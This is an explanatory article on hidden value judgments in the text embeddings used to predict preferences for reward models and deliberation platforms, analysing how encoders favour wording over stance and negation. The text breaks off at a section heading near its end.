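# Hidden value judgments in the embedding spaces used to represent preferences

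## How preferences come to be represented as vectors

A text embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a machine learning model assigns to a piece of text. Texts with similar content usually get vectors that lie close together, so a program can compare texts by measuring the angle or distance between their vectors. Search tools use embeddings to match queries to documents. Researchers also use them to represent preferences, such as which policy statements a citizen would endorse, which of two chatbot answers a user would prefer, or which question an audience member would want an expert to answer.

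A city that collects five hundred comments on its minimum wage will not get each resident to vote on all of them, and a company that trains a chatbot cannot have people rate every answer it might write. Embeddings offer a way to predict the missing judgments from the ones people have made. This works only if texts with nearby embeddings appeal to the same people. But the embedding model's developers determined which texts would be close together before anyone voted, and usually with other uses in mind.

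### From a comment to a predicted vote

Suppose a city asks its residents about the minimum wage and uses software to predict whether they would agree with each other's answers. A resident named Dana writes, "The minimum wage should rise to $15." The software has to predict that she would agree with a neighbour who writes, "Every employer ought to pay at least fifteen dollars an hour," but not with one who writes, "The minimum wage should not rise to $15."

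The software first passes all three comments through an encoder, the model that produces the embeddings. Many projects use a "frozen" encoder, which somebody else has trained and whose weights they leave unchanged. The encoder turns each comment into a vector, typically of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. A function called a scorer then uses the vectors to predict a preference. Some scorers are fixed formulas. Others have weights that the software adjusts until the scores match the recorded votes as closely as possible. It can then rank comments that nobody has voted on.

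Training on votes changes the scorer but not the vectors. If a frozen encoder gives two comments the same vector, the scorer can't distinguish them, however many votes it is trained on.

A toy encoder with four numbers per comment makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

| Comment | Topic | Wording A | Wording B | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana: "should rise to $15" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "ought to pay at least fifteen dollars" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
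| "should not rise to $15" | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Real embeddings have no labelled columns. Stance, if the encoder registers it at all, is usually smeared across many of the numbers.

### Three ways to score

Cosine similarity needs no votes. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. All three toy vectors have length 3, so for Dana's comment:

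- with "at least fifteen dollars": (4 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 9 = 0.56
- with "should not rise": (4 + 4 + 0 − 1) / 9 = 0.78

Cosine places Dana nearer to the comment she rejects because the shared wording adds 4 to the total, while the reversed stance subtracts only 1. These numbers are invented, but Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, produced the same reversal in real encoders with "hard triplets", test cases that set wording against stance. They distinguish semantic similarity (closeness in topic, wording and meaning) from preferential similarity (a person who endorses one text tends to endorse the other). The two often go together in ordinary discussion, so cosine carries some information about preferences. On comments from a real online conversation about Seattle's minimum wage, they found that cosine with the encoder sentence-T5-XL ranked the comment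 a participant preferred above one the participant liked less 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The Bradley-Terry model does a different job. It turns scores, wherever they come from, into the probability that someone prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

- scores of 2 and 1: 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 73%
- scores of 2 and 2: 1 / (1 + e^0) = 50%

Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). When the inputs are embeddings, each score is a function of the vector, and the simplest such function is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. If everyone shares one set of weights, everyone gets the same predicted ranking, and Dana and her opponent cannot both be right.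 Personalised reward models avoid this by letting the weights vary from person to person.

The exact probabilities may matter less than they seem to. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a system that only has to pick the better text only needs scores in the right order. They propose an ordinary classifier as an alternative to Bradley-Terry and compared the approaches across more than 12,000 experimental setups. Choosing one over the other does not change the underlying embeddings.

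In an ideal-point model each person is a point in space and prefers options that lie nearer to it. With u for the person and x for the option, the usual formula is

U = −‖u − x‖²

Suppose the city's software has learned to look at stance alone. Dana's own comment puts her at 1, and then:

- "at least fifteen dollars": −(1 − 1)² = 0
- "should not rise": −(1 − (−1))² = −4

With these utilities, Bradley-Terry gives a 98% chance that Dana prefers the comment she agrees with. With the cosine scores, it gives 44%, even though the embeddings are the same. The improvement came entirely from ignoring topic and wording. Switching from angle to distance does not fix the prediction by itself, because over all four columns the squared distance is 8 to the comment she agrees with and 4 to the other. For vectors of equal length, distance and cosine always produce the same ranking.

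A weighted sum and an ideal point also differ in which preferences they can represent. If a single coordinate tracks the proposed wage, a weighted sum implies that someone who likes $15 better than $10 must like $20 better still. An ideal point at $15 gives $10, $15 and $20 scores of −25, 0 and −25, so it can describe a resident who wants $15 and thinks $20 is too high. Many people prefer a middle value like this, and a system with the wrong scorer will misrepresent their preferences however good its encoder is.

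### Who represents preferences this way

AI developers use scorers of this kind as reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs. A reward model is usually a large language model whose weights the developers update, which makes it slow to train. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, argue that researchers should compute the embeddings once, store them, and train a small model on them. In their experiments, Gemma 2B, a small language model, turned each chatbot answer into 2,048 numbers, and a three-layer network with fewer than 0.6 million parameters learned to score the answers from those numbers. Training the network on 10,000 samples took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. Training a reward model by adapting Gemma 2B itself took 4,755 seconds on a graphics card.

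The small network trained on frozen embeddings matched the larger reward models on harmlessness data. On helpfulness data it fell behind the Gemma-based model, which gained more from better and more plentiful labels. This could be because the stored vectors omit or obscure some of what makes an answer helpful, but the small network itself could also be the limitation. The labels came from existing "golden" reward models rather than people, so Sun and colleagues measured how well frozen embeddings can reproduce another model's ranking. Human preferences could be easier or harder to recover.

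The other main use is online deliberation, where the choice of embedding can affect whose concerns reach a panel of experts. At a deliberative poll, hundreds of citizens discuss an issue and propose questions for the panel, which has time for perhaps ten. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks how fairly a slate of questions represents the participants. Because almost nothing is known about each participant beyond the question they proposed, the paper defines their utility for any other question as the cosine similarity between that question's embedding and the embedding of their own, without collecting votes or fitting a model.

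The fairness standard is justified representation, an idea from the mathematical study of voting. If the panel takes a slate of k questions from n participants, a group of n/k people with a shared interest deserves a question. The audit searches for a group whose members are all closer to some unasked question than any of them is to any question on the slate. It divides the size of the largest such group by n/k, and the slate passes if the result is below 1. Half of the twelve slates that human moderators chose in past deliberations failed.

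That verdict can be trusted only to the extent that cosine tracks what participants wanted. De and colleagues tested it on pairs of Quora questions that human annotators had marked as duplicates or not. Three encoders separated the two kinds about equally well, with an area under the curve between 0.868 and 0.876 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This tests whether two questions mean the same thing. It does not establish that someone who asked one question would be content to hear the other answered, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not check this with the participants because the deliberations were already over.

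De and colleagues checked whether the audit depends on the encoder, and the results are more mixed than the Quora scores would suggest. For one session of a 2023 forum on AI chatbots, with 272 participants and nine questions, a program picked the best possible slate according to OpenAI's embeddings. The slate scored 0.265 with those embeddings and 0.794 with another encoder, MiniLM. The largest group it leaves out has 8 members according to OpenAI's embeddings and 24 according to MiniLM. De and colleagues stress that such slates stay below 1 whichever encoder is used. This is true and somewhat reassuring, but two encoders with nearly equal scores on a standard test can still disagree by a factor of three about how many people a slate leaves out. The tool is now part of a platform that has hosted hundreds of deliberations in more than 50 countries.

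*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) describes how Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, combines text with votes. Each participant writes an opinion and votes on a few opinions by others. Remesh then fills in the missing votes with a model that combines language-model embeddings and latent factors, which are hidden traits estimated from voting patterns. Many of the votes used in the final selection are therefore predictions.

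*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model instead of an off-the-shelf encoder to predict people's preferences. Its process condenses many free-text opinions into a short slate of statements. To predict how someone would rate a new statement, it gives GPT-4o the person's survey answers and asks for a rating from 0 to 6. In a survey of 100 US residents about abortion, these predictions correctly ordered 86.7% of pairs with different true ratings.

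Fish and colleagues use vectors to find groups of like-minded people, because the language model did this badly when asked directly. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) had the same problem in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. To build the vectors, Fish and colleagues draw 50 bullet points at random from summaries of what participants wrote and have the model rate how far each participant agrees with each point. Those 50 ratings are the participant's vector. Unlike the coordinates from a standard encoder, each coordinate here corresponds to a readable phrase, so anyone can look down the list and notice if none of the fifty mentions small businesses.

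Polis, an open-source deliberation platform, builds its map of opinion from votes on comments, without using their text. It has existed since 2012, and *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) reports that it has been used in thousands of conversations tied to policy making. Participants write short comments and vote agree, disagree or pass on the comments of others. The 2021 paper *Polis*, by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, describes the method. The software records the votes as +1, −1 and 0 in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment, and fills each gap with the average vote on that comment. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, reduces the table to two dimensions, and a clustering step sorts the participants into two to five opinion groups. When Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to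 discuss whether Uber should operate there, the method needed no changes to handle Chinese. The main direction it found divided supporters of Uber from opponents.

Polis would place people who agree with "should rise to $15" on the opposite side of the map from people who agree with "should not rise to $15", because those who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. The similar wording of the two sentences has no effect. However, Polis can't place a new comment on the map until people vote on it, whereas an encoder can place it at once.

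Vote-based maps involve choices too. Polis drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven comments, and it compresses the votes into two dimensions. Small and colleagues would like the interface to show people semantically similar comments while they type, so that they can vote on one instead of posting a near-duplicate. A resident who starts to write "raise it to $15, but over five years" might then vote on "raise it to $15" and never post. The five-year condition would go unrecorded because the software had matched the two comments by their text alone.

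### What "value judgment" means here

From here on, "value judgment" means a decision about which differences between texts count, made before anyone has collected a preference. Someone decides, for example, that "raise it at once" and "raise it over five years" are close enough to treat as the same, or that "should" and "should not" are only slightly different. The decision may be deliberate, but more often it is a side effect of training and testing encoders, which developers mostly do on tasks like retrieving documents and matching paraphrases. The two timetables are near-duplicates for the purposes of a search engine, but the difference between them might be all that matters to the owner of a small café.

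When an encoder places Dana next to her opponent, the value judgment lies in using that distance as though it measured agreement. The encoder itself has no view about wages, so the judgment belongs to the people who built it and the people who chose it for this purpose.

Researchers have made a similar point about later stages. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that many machine learning systems already work as voting procedures, though no one has examined them as such. Their best-known example is the training of reward models. When people disagree, standard training objectives can combine their preferences by something like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every rival it beats on each ballot, even if the designers meant to take no position on how to combine them. Hafid and colleagues add that designers of deliberation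 platforms build their algorithms around judgments about what makes an opinion worth selecting, and seldom make those judgments transparent to participants. The embedding is chosen before any of these stages, and it limits which preferences are available to any voting rule.

A value judgment in an embedding space matters in practice if it erases or distorts a preference distinction, meaning a difference between two texts that changes which of them some person prefers. Its presence alone is no objection to a system, because every representation leaves something out.

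### Four ways a preference distinction can fail

A distinction between two texts is *lost* when they get nearly the same vector. If "at once" and "over five years" have identical embeddings, every scorer gives them identical scores, and the Bradley-Terry model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, regardless of how people voted. If their vectors x and y are very close but not identical, a weighted sum with weights w can separate their scores by at most ‖w‖ × ‖x − y‖, so only very large weights can produce a visible gap. Recovering a completely lost distinction requires a different encoder or information from outside the text.

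In Dana's case, the distinction is *outweighed*. Her vector contains her stance, but cosine similarity gives wording more influence. The encoder can stay as it is, because a scorer that puts more weight on stance gets the answer right. The cosine result alone is therefore not a reason to conclude that the encoder cannot tell support from opposition, or to discard the embedding.

Other distinctions are present in the embedding but hard to learn. Suppose the two timetables differ only by 0.02 in one coordinate. A Bradley-Terry model predicts an 88% preference for one of them when their scores differ by 2, so the weight on that coordinate has to reach 100. Most training methods discourage large weights to avoid fitting noise, and it takes many consistent votes to overcome that. A reward-model project with 10,000 comparisons might have enough votes, but a deliberation in which each participant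 has typed a single question will not.

A representation is *skewed* when it predicts some people's preferences, or some views, better than others. Averages hide this. If the city's software is right 80% of the time for 900 residents and no better than a coin flip for the other 100, its overall accuracy is still 77%. Any of the other failures can cause skew if it affects one group more than others, for instance if the residents who care about the timetable are mostly small employers. Differences in how people write can also cause it. Fish and colleagues summarise participants' answers before grouping them, partly because this might reduce bias from differences in writing style. But summarising requires deciding which differences to keep, and a summary could omit a resident's point if it depended on the phrasing.

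## Why statements on the same topic sit close together even when they disagree

Dana's comment and her opponent's share a topic and almost every word. Encoders place such comments close together because developers train them mostly on examples where recognising the topic is enough to get the right answer.

### How an encoder learns which texts are close

Developers train most text encoders by contrastive learning. They give the encoder pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a page that answers it, or a sentence and its paraphrase. They then adjust the encoder's weights so that paired texts end up close together and other texts end up far apart. Developers trained the widely used encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 on a billion pairs.

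A typical round of training goes like this:

1. The software draws a batch of pairs at random, say 16, and embeds every text.
2. It takes the first text of a pair as the anchor and its partner as the positive.
3. It uses the partners of the other 15 anchors as negatives, so nobody has to label any.
4. It computes a loss, which is high when a negative is about as close to the anchor as the positive is, and changes the encoder's weights to reduce it.

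Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, give the usual loss. For one anchor, with the temperature τ that developers often add to magnify small differences, it is

loss = −log [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(s₋/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and the positive, and the sum runs over the similarities s₋ between the anchor and each negative.

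Suppose Dana's comment has a similarity of 0.80 to its paraphrase and 0.10 to each of 15 texts about football, gardening and tax returns. With τ = 0.05, the loss is about 0.00001, so the encoder learns almost nothing from this anchor. If one of the 15 were "The minimum wage should not rise to $15", at a similarity of 0.85, the loss would be 1.31 and training would push that sentence away from Dana's comment. But a small random batch from a billion pairs will almost never contain a sentence and its opposite, so the encoder can reach a very low loss by learning about topics and vocabulary, with few corrections on stance.

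Some developers add hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the anchor but do not belong with it. Whether a model learns stance from these depends on which texts the developer thinks belong together. Someone who searches for "$15 minimum wage" may be glad to find an article against it, so a search company could reasonably use that article as a positive. By contrast, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) wanted their models to learn stance in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*. They built each batch from examples about different claims, so that the software would not treat a good match as a negative. This precaution is sensible, but it means that a model mostly learns topic from the other texts in a batch and has to learn stance from the hard negatives.

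Contrastive training also starts from a language model that already tends to place opposing statements on the same topic close together. Truong and colleagues explain that such models learn to represent a word from the words around it, which makes them insensitive to opposites. For example, "legal" and "illegal" appear in much the same sentences, so the model represents them similarly.

### What the benchmarks reward

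Developers compare encoders on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which has 56 datasets in its standard English version. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points out that MTEB is weighted towards retrieval, classification and clustering, and an encoder can do fairly well on those tasks by getting the topic right.

Other datasets in the benchmark ask how similar two sentences are, and compare the encoder's answers with human ratings. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rating scale is:

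- 0: different topics
- 0.2: same topic, but not equivalent
- 0.4: not equivalent, but some shared details
- 0.6: roughly equivalent, but some important information differs or is missing
- 0.8: mostly equivalent, with unimportant differences
- 1: completely equivalent

The scale has no level for sentences that contradict each other. An annotator could reasonably rate "should rise to $15" and "should not rise to $15" at 0.2 or 0.6, but a 0 would be hard to justify because both sentences are about the same thing. An encoder that reproduced these ratings perfectly would place Dana's statement closer to her opponent's than to a statement about parking.

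Training an encoder to handle negation better can even lower its average benchmark score. Truong and colleagues retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 on sentences and their negations, and its score on one negation test rose from 8.1% to 40.6%. But its MTEB average fell from 58.8 to 57.1, with the largest loss in retrieval, so a developer who chose by that average would keep the original model.

### How little a negation moves an embedding

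Cao measured the effect of negation on sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair. Cao then checked whether the sentence was closer to its own negation or to its partner, averaging over a range of encoders that do well on MTEB:

| Human rating of the original pair | Negation closer than the partner |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99.3% |
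| 0.6 to 0.8 | 51.6% |
| 0.8 to 1 | about 23% |

The first row is not very surprising, because "The horse is not white" is arguably more similar to "The horse is white" than a sentence about something else is. The last row is more worrying, because the partner sentences there mean nearly the same as the original, yet the negation is closer to it in almost a quarter of cases. For the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine encoders gave the negation a higher similarity score than a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96, and the ninth scored them equally.

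Truong and colleagues give an example closer to politics. With all-mpnet-base-v2, "Global warming is real" has a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 to a sentence saying that global warming is undoubtedly real. This encoder's 8.1% score comes from NevIR, a test made of pairs of contrasting search queries, each with its own correct document. The encoder has to rank the two documents correctly for both queries, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. An encoder that ranks the documents the same way for both queries gets exactly one query right and fails the pair, which explains a score this far below chance more simply than the idea that the encoder reads negation backwards.

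In these examples the negation usually shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does, so word overlap could explain much of the result. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives one example where the overlap is nearly the same. It uses an encoder called SONAR to embed a long sentence which says that grant funding "may be available". A harmless edit that added two words, "may very well be available", had a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Adding one word to reverse the meaning, "may not be available", gave a similarity of 0.98.

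Newer encoders accept instructions, so a user can ask for a stance. When Sparacino and colleagues asked Qwen3-Embedding-8B for arguments that support or attack a claim, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but took the wrong side. With equal numbers of arguments on each side, a model that always found the right topic but ignored the requested stance would be wrong about half the time. Deleting a stance word such as "supporting" from the query changed the query's similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average.

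The same weakness appears in encoders that match text to images or sounds. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, asked CLIP, an image-text encoder, for pictures of an object and then for pictures without it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), two audio-language encoders placed a negated request at least as close to its affirmative version as to a true paraphrase.

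Alshehri and colleagues also found that adding "not" moves CLIP's text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, whatever the object is. When they amplified the part of the query vector that the object's name could not account for, the chance that a picture without the object outranked one with it rose from 12% to about 66%. In the original score, the object's name had outweighed the "not", just as wording outweighs stance in Dana's case.

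### Earlier ways to measure the distance between opinions

The problem predates current encoders. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (Gurukar, Ajwani and colleagues, 2020) describes two comments on a US presidential debate. One calls Hillary Clinton presidential and Donald Trump manipulative, and the other swaps the names. Both comments contain the same words and have the same overall sentiment, so methods that compare words or overall sentiment treat them as near-identical.

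Gurukar and colleagues proposed to represent an opinion by the subjects it mentions and the attitude it takes to each. Their program matches the subjects of two opinions and, in its simplest version, averages the differences in attitude:

distance = Σ |attitude₁ − attitude₂| / (2 × number of matched subjects)

If one comment blames video games for violence (−1) and another praises computer games (+1), the program matches the two kinds of game and calculates a distance of 2/2 = 1, the maximum. Groups formed with this measure agreed with human labels up to 56 times better than groups formed with earlier methods. The ratio is this large partly because some earlier methods barely agreed with the labels.

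*From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) similarly lists the concepts that matter in a debate and records whether an argument is for (1), against (−1) or neutral (0) on each. Two arguments can therefore agree on some concepts and disagree on others. Such measures are designed to separate stance from wording, but a person or program has to choose the concepts, and a concern missing from the list has no effect on the distance between arguments.

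### Splitting similarity into preference and nuisance

Blair and colleagues formalize the conflict between stance and wording. They assume that, for a given topic, a few directions in the embedding space contain all the information about stance and values. They call these directions the preference subspace, S, and treat everything at right angles to S, such as wording and style, as nuisance.

Take an anchor a (a participant's own comment), a statement p that the participant prefers, and a statement n that they like less. If all embeddings have length 1, the cosine margin splits into two parts:

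cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ_S + Δ_T

- preference part: Δ_S = a_S · (p_S − n_S)
- nuisance part: Δ_T = a_⊥ · (p_⊥ − n_⊥)

The subscript S marks the part of a vector inside the preference subspace, and ⊥ marks the rest. Cosine picks the right statement when the sum is positive. The sum weights both parts equally, so a difference in wording counts as much as an equally large difference in stance.

In the toy encoder from the first section, stance is a single column. For Dana's comment, the one she agrees with and the one she rejects:

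- Δ_S = 1 × (1 − (−1)) / 9 = 0.22
- Δ_T = 2 × (0 − 2) / 9 = −0.44

The sum is −0.22, the gap between the two cosines calculated there (0.56 and 0.78). Stance raises the right comment's cosine relative to the wrong one's, but wording lowers it by twice as much.

Cosine also leaves something out. If people follow an ideal-point model inside S, the margin in their utility is

2Δ_S + ‖n_S‖² − ‖p_S‖²

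The last two terms depend only on the statements, not on who is judging them. Blair and colleagues suggest that they might reflect a statement's quality. Cosine leaves them out and adds Δ_T, which is not part of the formula.

The main example uses a comment that begins "It should be legal" and continues, "Religion has no place in politics if we truly want to be free." A reversed version changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". A paraphrase that agrees with the original says, in new words, that freedom requires legislation to stay secular. With Sentence-T5-XL, the reversed version has a similarity of 0.87 to the original, while the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.82.

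The margin is therefore −0.05, but the two similarities do not determine how it splits into Δ_S and Δ_T. Δ_S could be 0.02 and Δ_T −0.07, or Δ_S could be 0.20 and Δ_T −0.25. If stance favours the paraphrase, nuisance outweighs it by 0.05. The paraphrase also omits the claim that "it" should be legal, so some of the gap may come from missing content rather than new wording.

### What cosine gets right in real deliberations

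To find out how often this matters, Blair and colleagues assembled 11 datasets with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Three are surveys from the work on generative social choice, in which people rated AI-written statements, and the other eight are discussions on Remesh and Polis. Each test compares a participant's own text with two statements, one of which the participant rated higher. Cosine similarity is correct if it is greater for the higher-rated statement.

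The table shows the size of each full dataset and the accuracy (%) of two encoders on the participants held out for testing. Sentence-T5-XL, from 2022, had the highest average of the 25 existing encoders compared. Voyage-4-large belongs to the newest family, which Voyage AI released in January 2026.

| Dataset | Participants | Comparisons | Sentence-T5-XL | Voyage-4-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: abortion, first group | 100 | 846 | 81.1 | 69.9 |
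| Survey: abortion, second group | 100 | 3,513 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Survey: chatbot personalisation | 100 | 1,104 | 69.7 | 63.7 |
| Remesh: campus protests | 298 | 21,989 | 65.8 | 60.0 |
| Remesh: foreign intervention | 289 | 12,428 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Remesh: right to assemble | 295 | 28,340 | 69.9 | 69.0 |
| Polis: Seattle minimum wage | 13 | 1,103 | 60.7 | 55.4 |
| Polis: Bowling Green | 222 | 1,363,191 | 57.6 | 58.3 |
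| Polis: Brexit | 11 | 2,468 | 56.4 | 50.3 |
| Polis: Canadian electoral reform | 19 | 19,366 | 55.5 | 48.3 |
| Polis: basic income in New Zealand | 15 | 4,643 | 69.2 | 63.6 |
| Mean | | | 65.2 | 60.5 |

The other two Voyage 4 models average 60.1% and 59.3%, so the problem persists in newer encoders. Changing the instruction also did not help Qwen2-1.5B, an older Qwen encoder than the one above. It scored 53.8% both with an ordinary web-search instruction and with an instruction to find statements with the same stance and values.

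The small Polis datasets deserve little weight individually, because the test group has only four people for Brexit and five for basic income. Counting each person equally, rather than each comparison, changes sentence-T5-XL's accuracy from 56.4% to 69.9% on Brexit and from 69.2% to 55.0% on basic income. Some comments are also too short to reveal much. GPT-4o classified the errors that remained after Blair and colleagues retrained the encoder. It attributed 73% of those in the Bowling Green data to a lack of information in the participant's own text, which no encoder can fix.

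In their second measurement, they looked at how often people approve of statements near their own. For the eight datasets with agree-or-disagree votes, they sorted the statements each participant had voted on into fifths by cosine similarity to the participant's own text. For all four encoders they tried, approval rose with each fifth, from least to most similar, by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points in total.

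Two further results support this. In the surveys, where people rated statements from 0 to 6, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and rating was 0.44, 0.42 and 0.25. When Blair and colleagues grouped Remesh participants by the embeddings of their comments, participants approved of comments from their own group 5.6 percentage points more often, on average, than comments from other groups. These effects are real but modest for a system that will represent people.

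### What happens when wording and stance conflict

Approval could rise with similarity because the encoder captures stance, or because people who agree tend to use similar words. To separate these explanations, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite real participants' comments into 875 hard triplets. They told it to write a distractor that kept almost the same words but flipped the stance, and a match that kept the stance but completely changed the vocabulary and sentence structure.

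| Encoder | Hard triplets (%) | Natural data (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 6.3 | 59.2 | 52.9 |
| all-mpnet-base | 8.2 | 57.8 | 49.6 |
| e5-large-v2 | 26.7 | 60.4 | 33.7 |
| Sentence-T5-XL | 48.3 | 65.2 | 16.9 |

BGE-large picks the reversed statement almost 94% of the time, while Sentence-T5-XL picks it about half the time. The Voyage 4 models have results only on natural data, so they might do better or worse than these four.

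GPT-4o's labels may be wrong in places, since no participant voted on the rewritten statements. In the example in its instructions, the anchor says that renewable energy must come before everything else. The match calls dependence on fossil fuels "our greatest threat", which the anchor never said. The distractor says renewable energy is worth considering but shouldn't come first, which is a milder position rather than the opposite one. Still, such errors cannot explain the results for the weakest encoders. If a tenth of the labels were reversed, BGE-large's true accuracy would be at most 16.3%.

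### Does the signal in natural data come from wording?

The hard triplets alone do not establish Blair and colleagues' conclusion that cosine's apparent success on natural data comes "almost entirely" from nuisance that happens to correlate with preference. An encoder could fail on every hard triplet and still succeed on ordinary comments purely because of stance. This would happen if stance always added 0.04 to the margin, while wording added or subtracted up to 0.03 at random on ordinary comments but subtracted 0.09 on hard triplets.

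The gap in wording is extreme. Blair and colleagues measured word overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both, on 2,000 triplets made with the same instructions. It averaged 0.70 between the anchor and the distractor and 0.12 between the anchor and the match. Two residents writing independently will seldom produce comments that share 70% of their words. The hard triplets show that wording outweighs stance when the difference in wording is this large, but they don't show which matters more in ordinary comparisons.

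Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, shows how much the design of such a test matters. He had a language model generate variants of short instructions that either kept or reversed the decision, in wording that was either close to the original or distant from it. The results below are areas under the curve, where 0.5 is again chance and 0 means that every opposing variant scores above every agreeing one:

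- Close-worded opposites against distant-worded agreements, the same contrast as in a hard triplet: exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, and never above 0.04.
- Opposites against agreements with similar word overlap: between 0.440 and 0.815, for the same encoders.

Some encoders remained at chance in the fairer test, but a BGE encoder scored 0.90 on one task and 0.79 on the other when Frias compared reversals directly with equally close paraphrases. BGE-large, which got 6.3% on hard triplets, belongs to the same family, so its low score probably does not mean that it cannot detect stance. The evidence is thin because Frias used ten pairs per category and one annotator, and tested software and clinical instructions instead of political opinions. Frias also notes that people often reverse a statement by adding a word or two but restate one by changing most of the words. Hard triplets are extreme, but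 real discussions will contain some comparisons like them.

Blair and colleagues have stronger evidence from another experiment, in which they retrained sentence-T5-XL on hard triplets. In one version they swapped the labels in 90% of the examples, which taught the encoder to favour wording over stance. Its accuracy fell to 17.3% on hard triplets, but only from 65.2% to 61.2% on natural data. Retraining with the correct labels raised accuracy to 80.0% on hard triplets and to only 68.6% on natural data. Across these versions, accuracy varies by 63 points on hard triplets and by 7 on natural data. If the encoder relied mainly on stance to classify natural data, teaching it to favour wording should have lowered its accuracy there by more.

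Features other than stance therefore probably supply much of the signal in natural data. The evidence does not support "almost entirely", because neither experiment measures Δ_S and Δ_T on ordinary comments. A more direct test would use real votes on pairs of statements that overlap equally with the participant's own words, and measure how much accuracy remains.

Measuring the two parts would also require knowing where S is. The formula holds for any subspace, but it may be wrong to assume that a small S contains everything relevant to preference and that style lies at right angles to it. If a change of tone moved embeddings at 60 degrees to the stance direction, half the length of each move (cos 60° = 0.5) would register as a change of stance. This seems likely, since many words convey both tone and stance. For example, writing "death tax" instead of "estate tax" changes both.

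Votes do not determine where S is either. Blair and colleagues used votes to estimate S in both the original sentence-T5-XL and the retrained version. The two estimates predicted natural votes about equally well (77.6% and 78.0%) but differed on hard triplets (81.1% and 87.4%). Blair and colleagues suspect that the estimate for the original model included directions that merely correlate with approval. Such directions cannot be distinguished from preference using natural data alone.

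The theme of a comment, which the hard triplets treat as nuisance, may matter to people too. Suppose residents who write about rent mostly want a higher minimum wage, and residents who write about closing shops mostly do not. An encoder that sorted comments only by theme would predict their votes fairly well. It would fail on a hard triplet, where the distractor keeps the theme and reverses the stance, but the theme is part of what residents want the city to consider. Gurukar and colleagues describe two supporters of Brexit, one who accepts an economic loss in return for much less immigration and one who expects prosperity and more immigrants. They would vote the same way in a referendum but could want opposite immigration laws afterwards.

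## What a vector space of fixed dimension cannot represent

Retraining can move comments within the embedding space, but it normally doesn't change the number of coordinates. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 produces 768 numbers for every text, and *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest encoders in research produce about 4,096. A fixed number of coordinates limits which preferences a simple scorer can represent. The limit is surprisingly loose for one person, but it tightens when many people share a space or when predictions need some room for error.

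### When two texts get the same vector

No scorer can separate two comments that have the same vector, however many dimensions the vector has. Many encoders process only the first few hundred words of a text, so they give identical vectors to two long submissions that differ only in their last paragraph. Weller and colleagues note that web-scale search engines also shorten vectors or round their numbers to save space, which can make close vectors identical.

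For vectors that are close but not identical, the limit on weighted sums from the first section extends to other scorers. It depends on how steep the scorer is. A scorer f has Lipschitz constant L if, for all vectors x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × ‖x − y‖

For a weighted sum, the Lipschitz constant L is the length of the weight vector. A neural network usually has one too, but it is harder to calculate.

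The sentence about grant funding in the previous section had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to a version that reversed its meaning. If both vectors have length 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2. Scoring by cosine similarity to a participant's own comment has L = 1, so the two versions' scores can differ by at most 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that the participant prefers one version to the other is then at most 55%. A prediction of 88% requires a score difference of 2, and therefore an L of at least 10.

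Developers can make a scorer steeper, but this also magnifies differences that should not matter. The harmless edit of the same sentence had a similarity of 0.96 to the original, so it lies 0.28 away, further than the reversal. A scorer has to be steep in the direction of the reversal and nearly flat in the direction of the harmless edit, and it can learn which direction is which only from votes.

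### One person's choices are easy to fit

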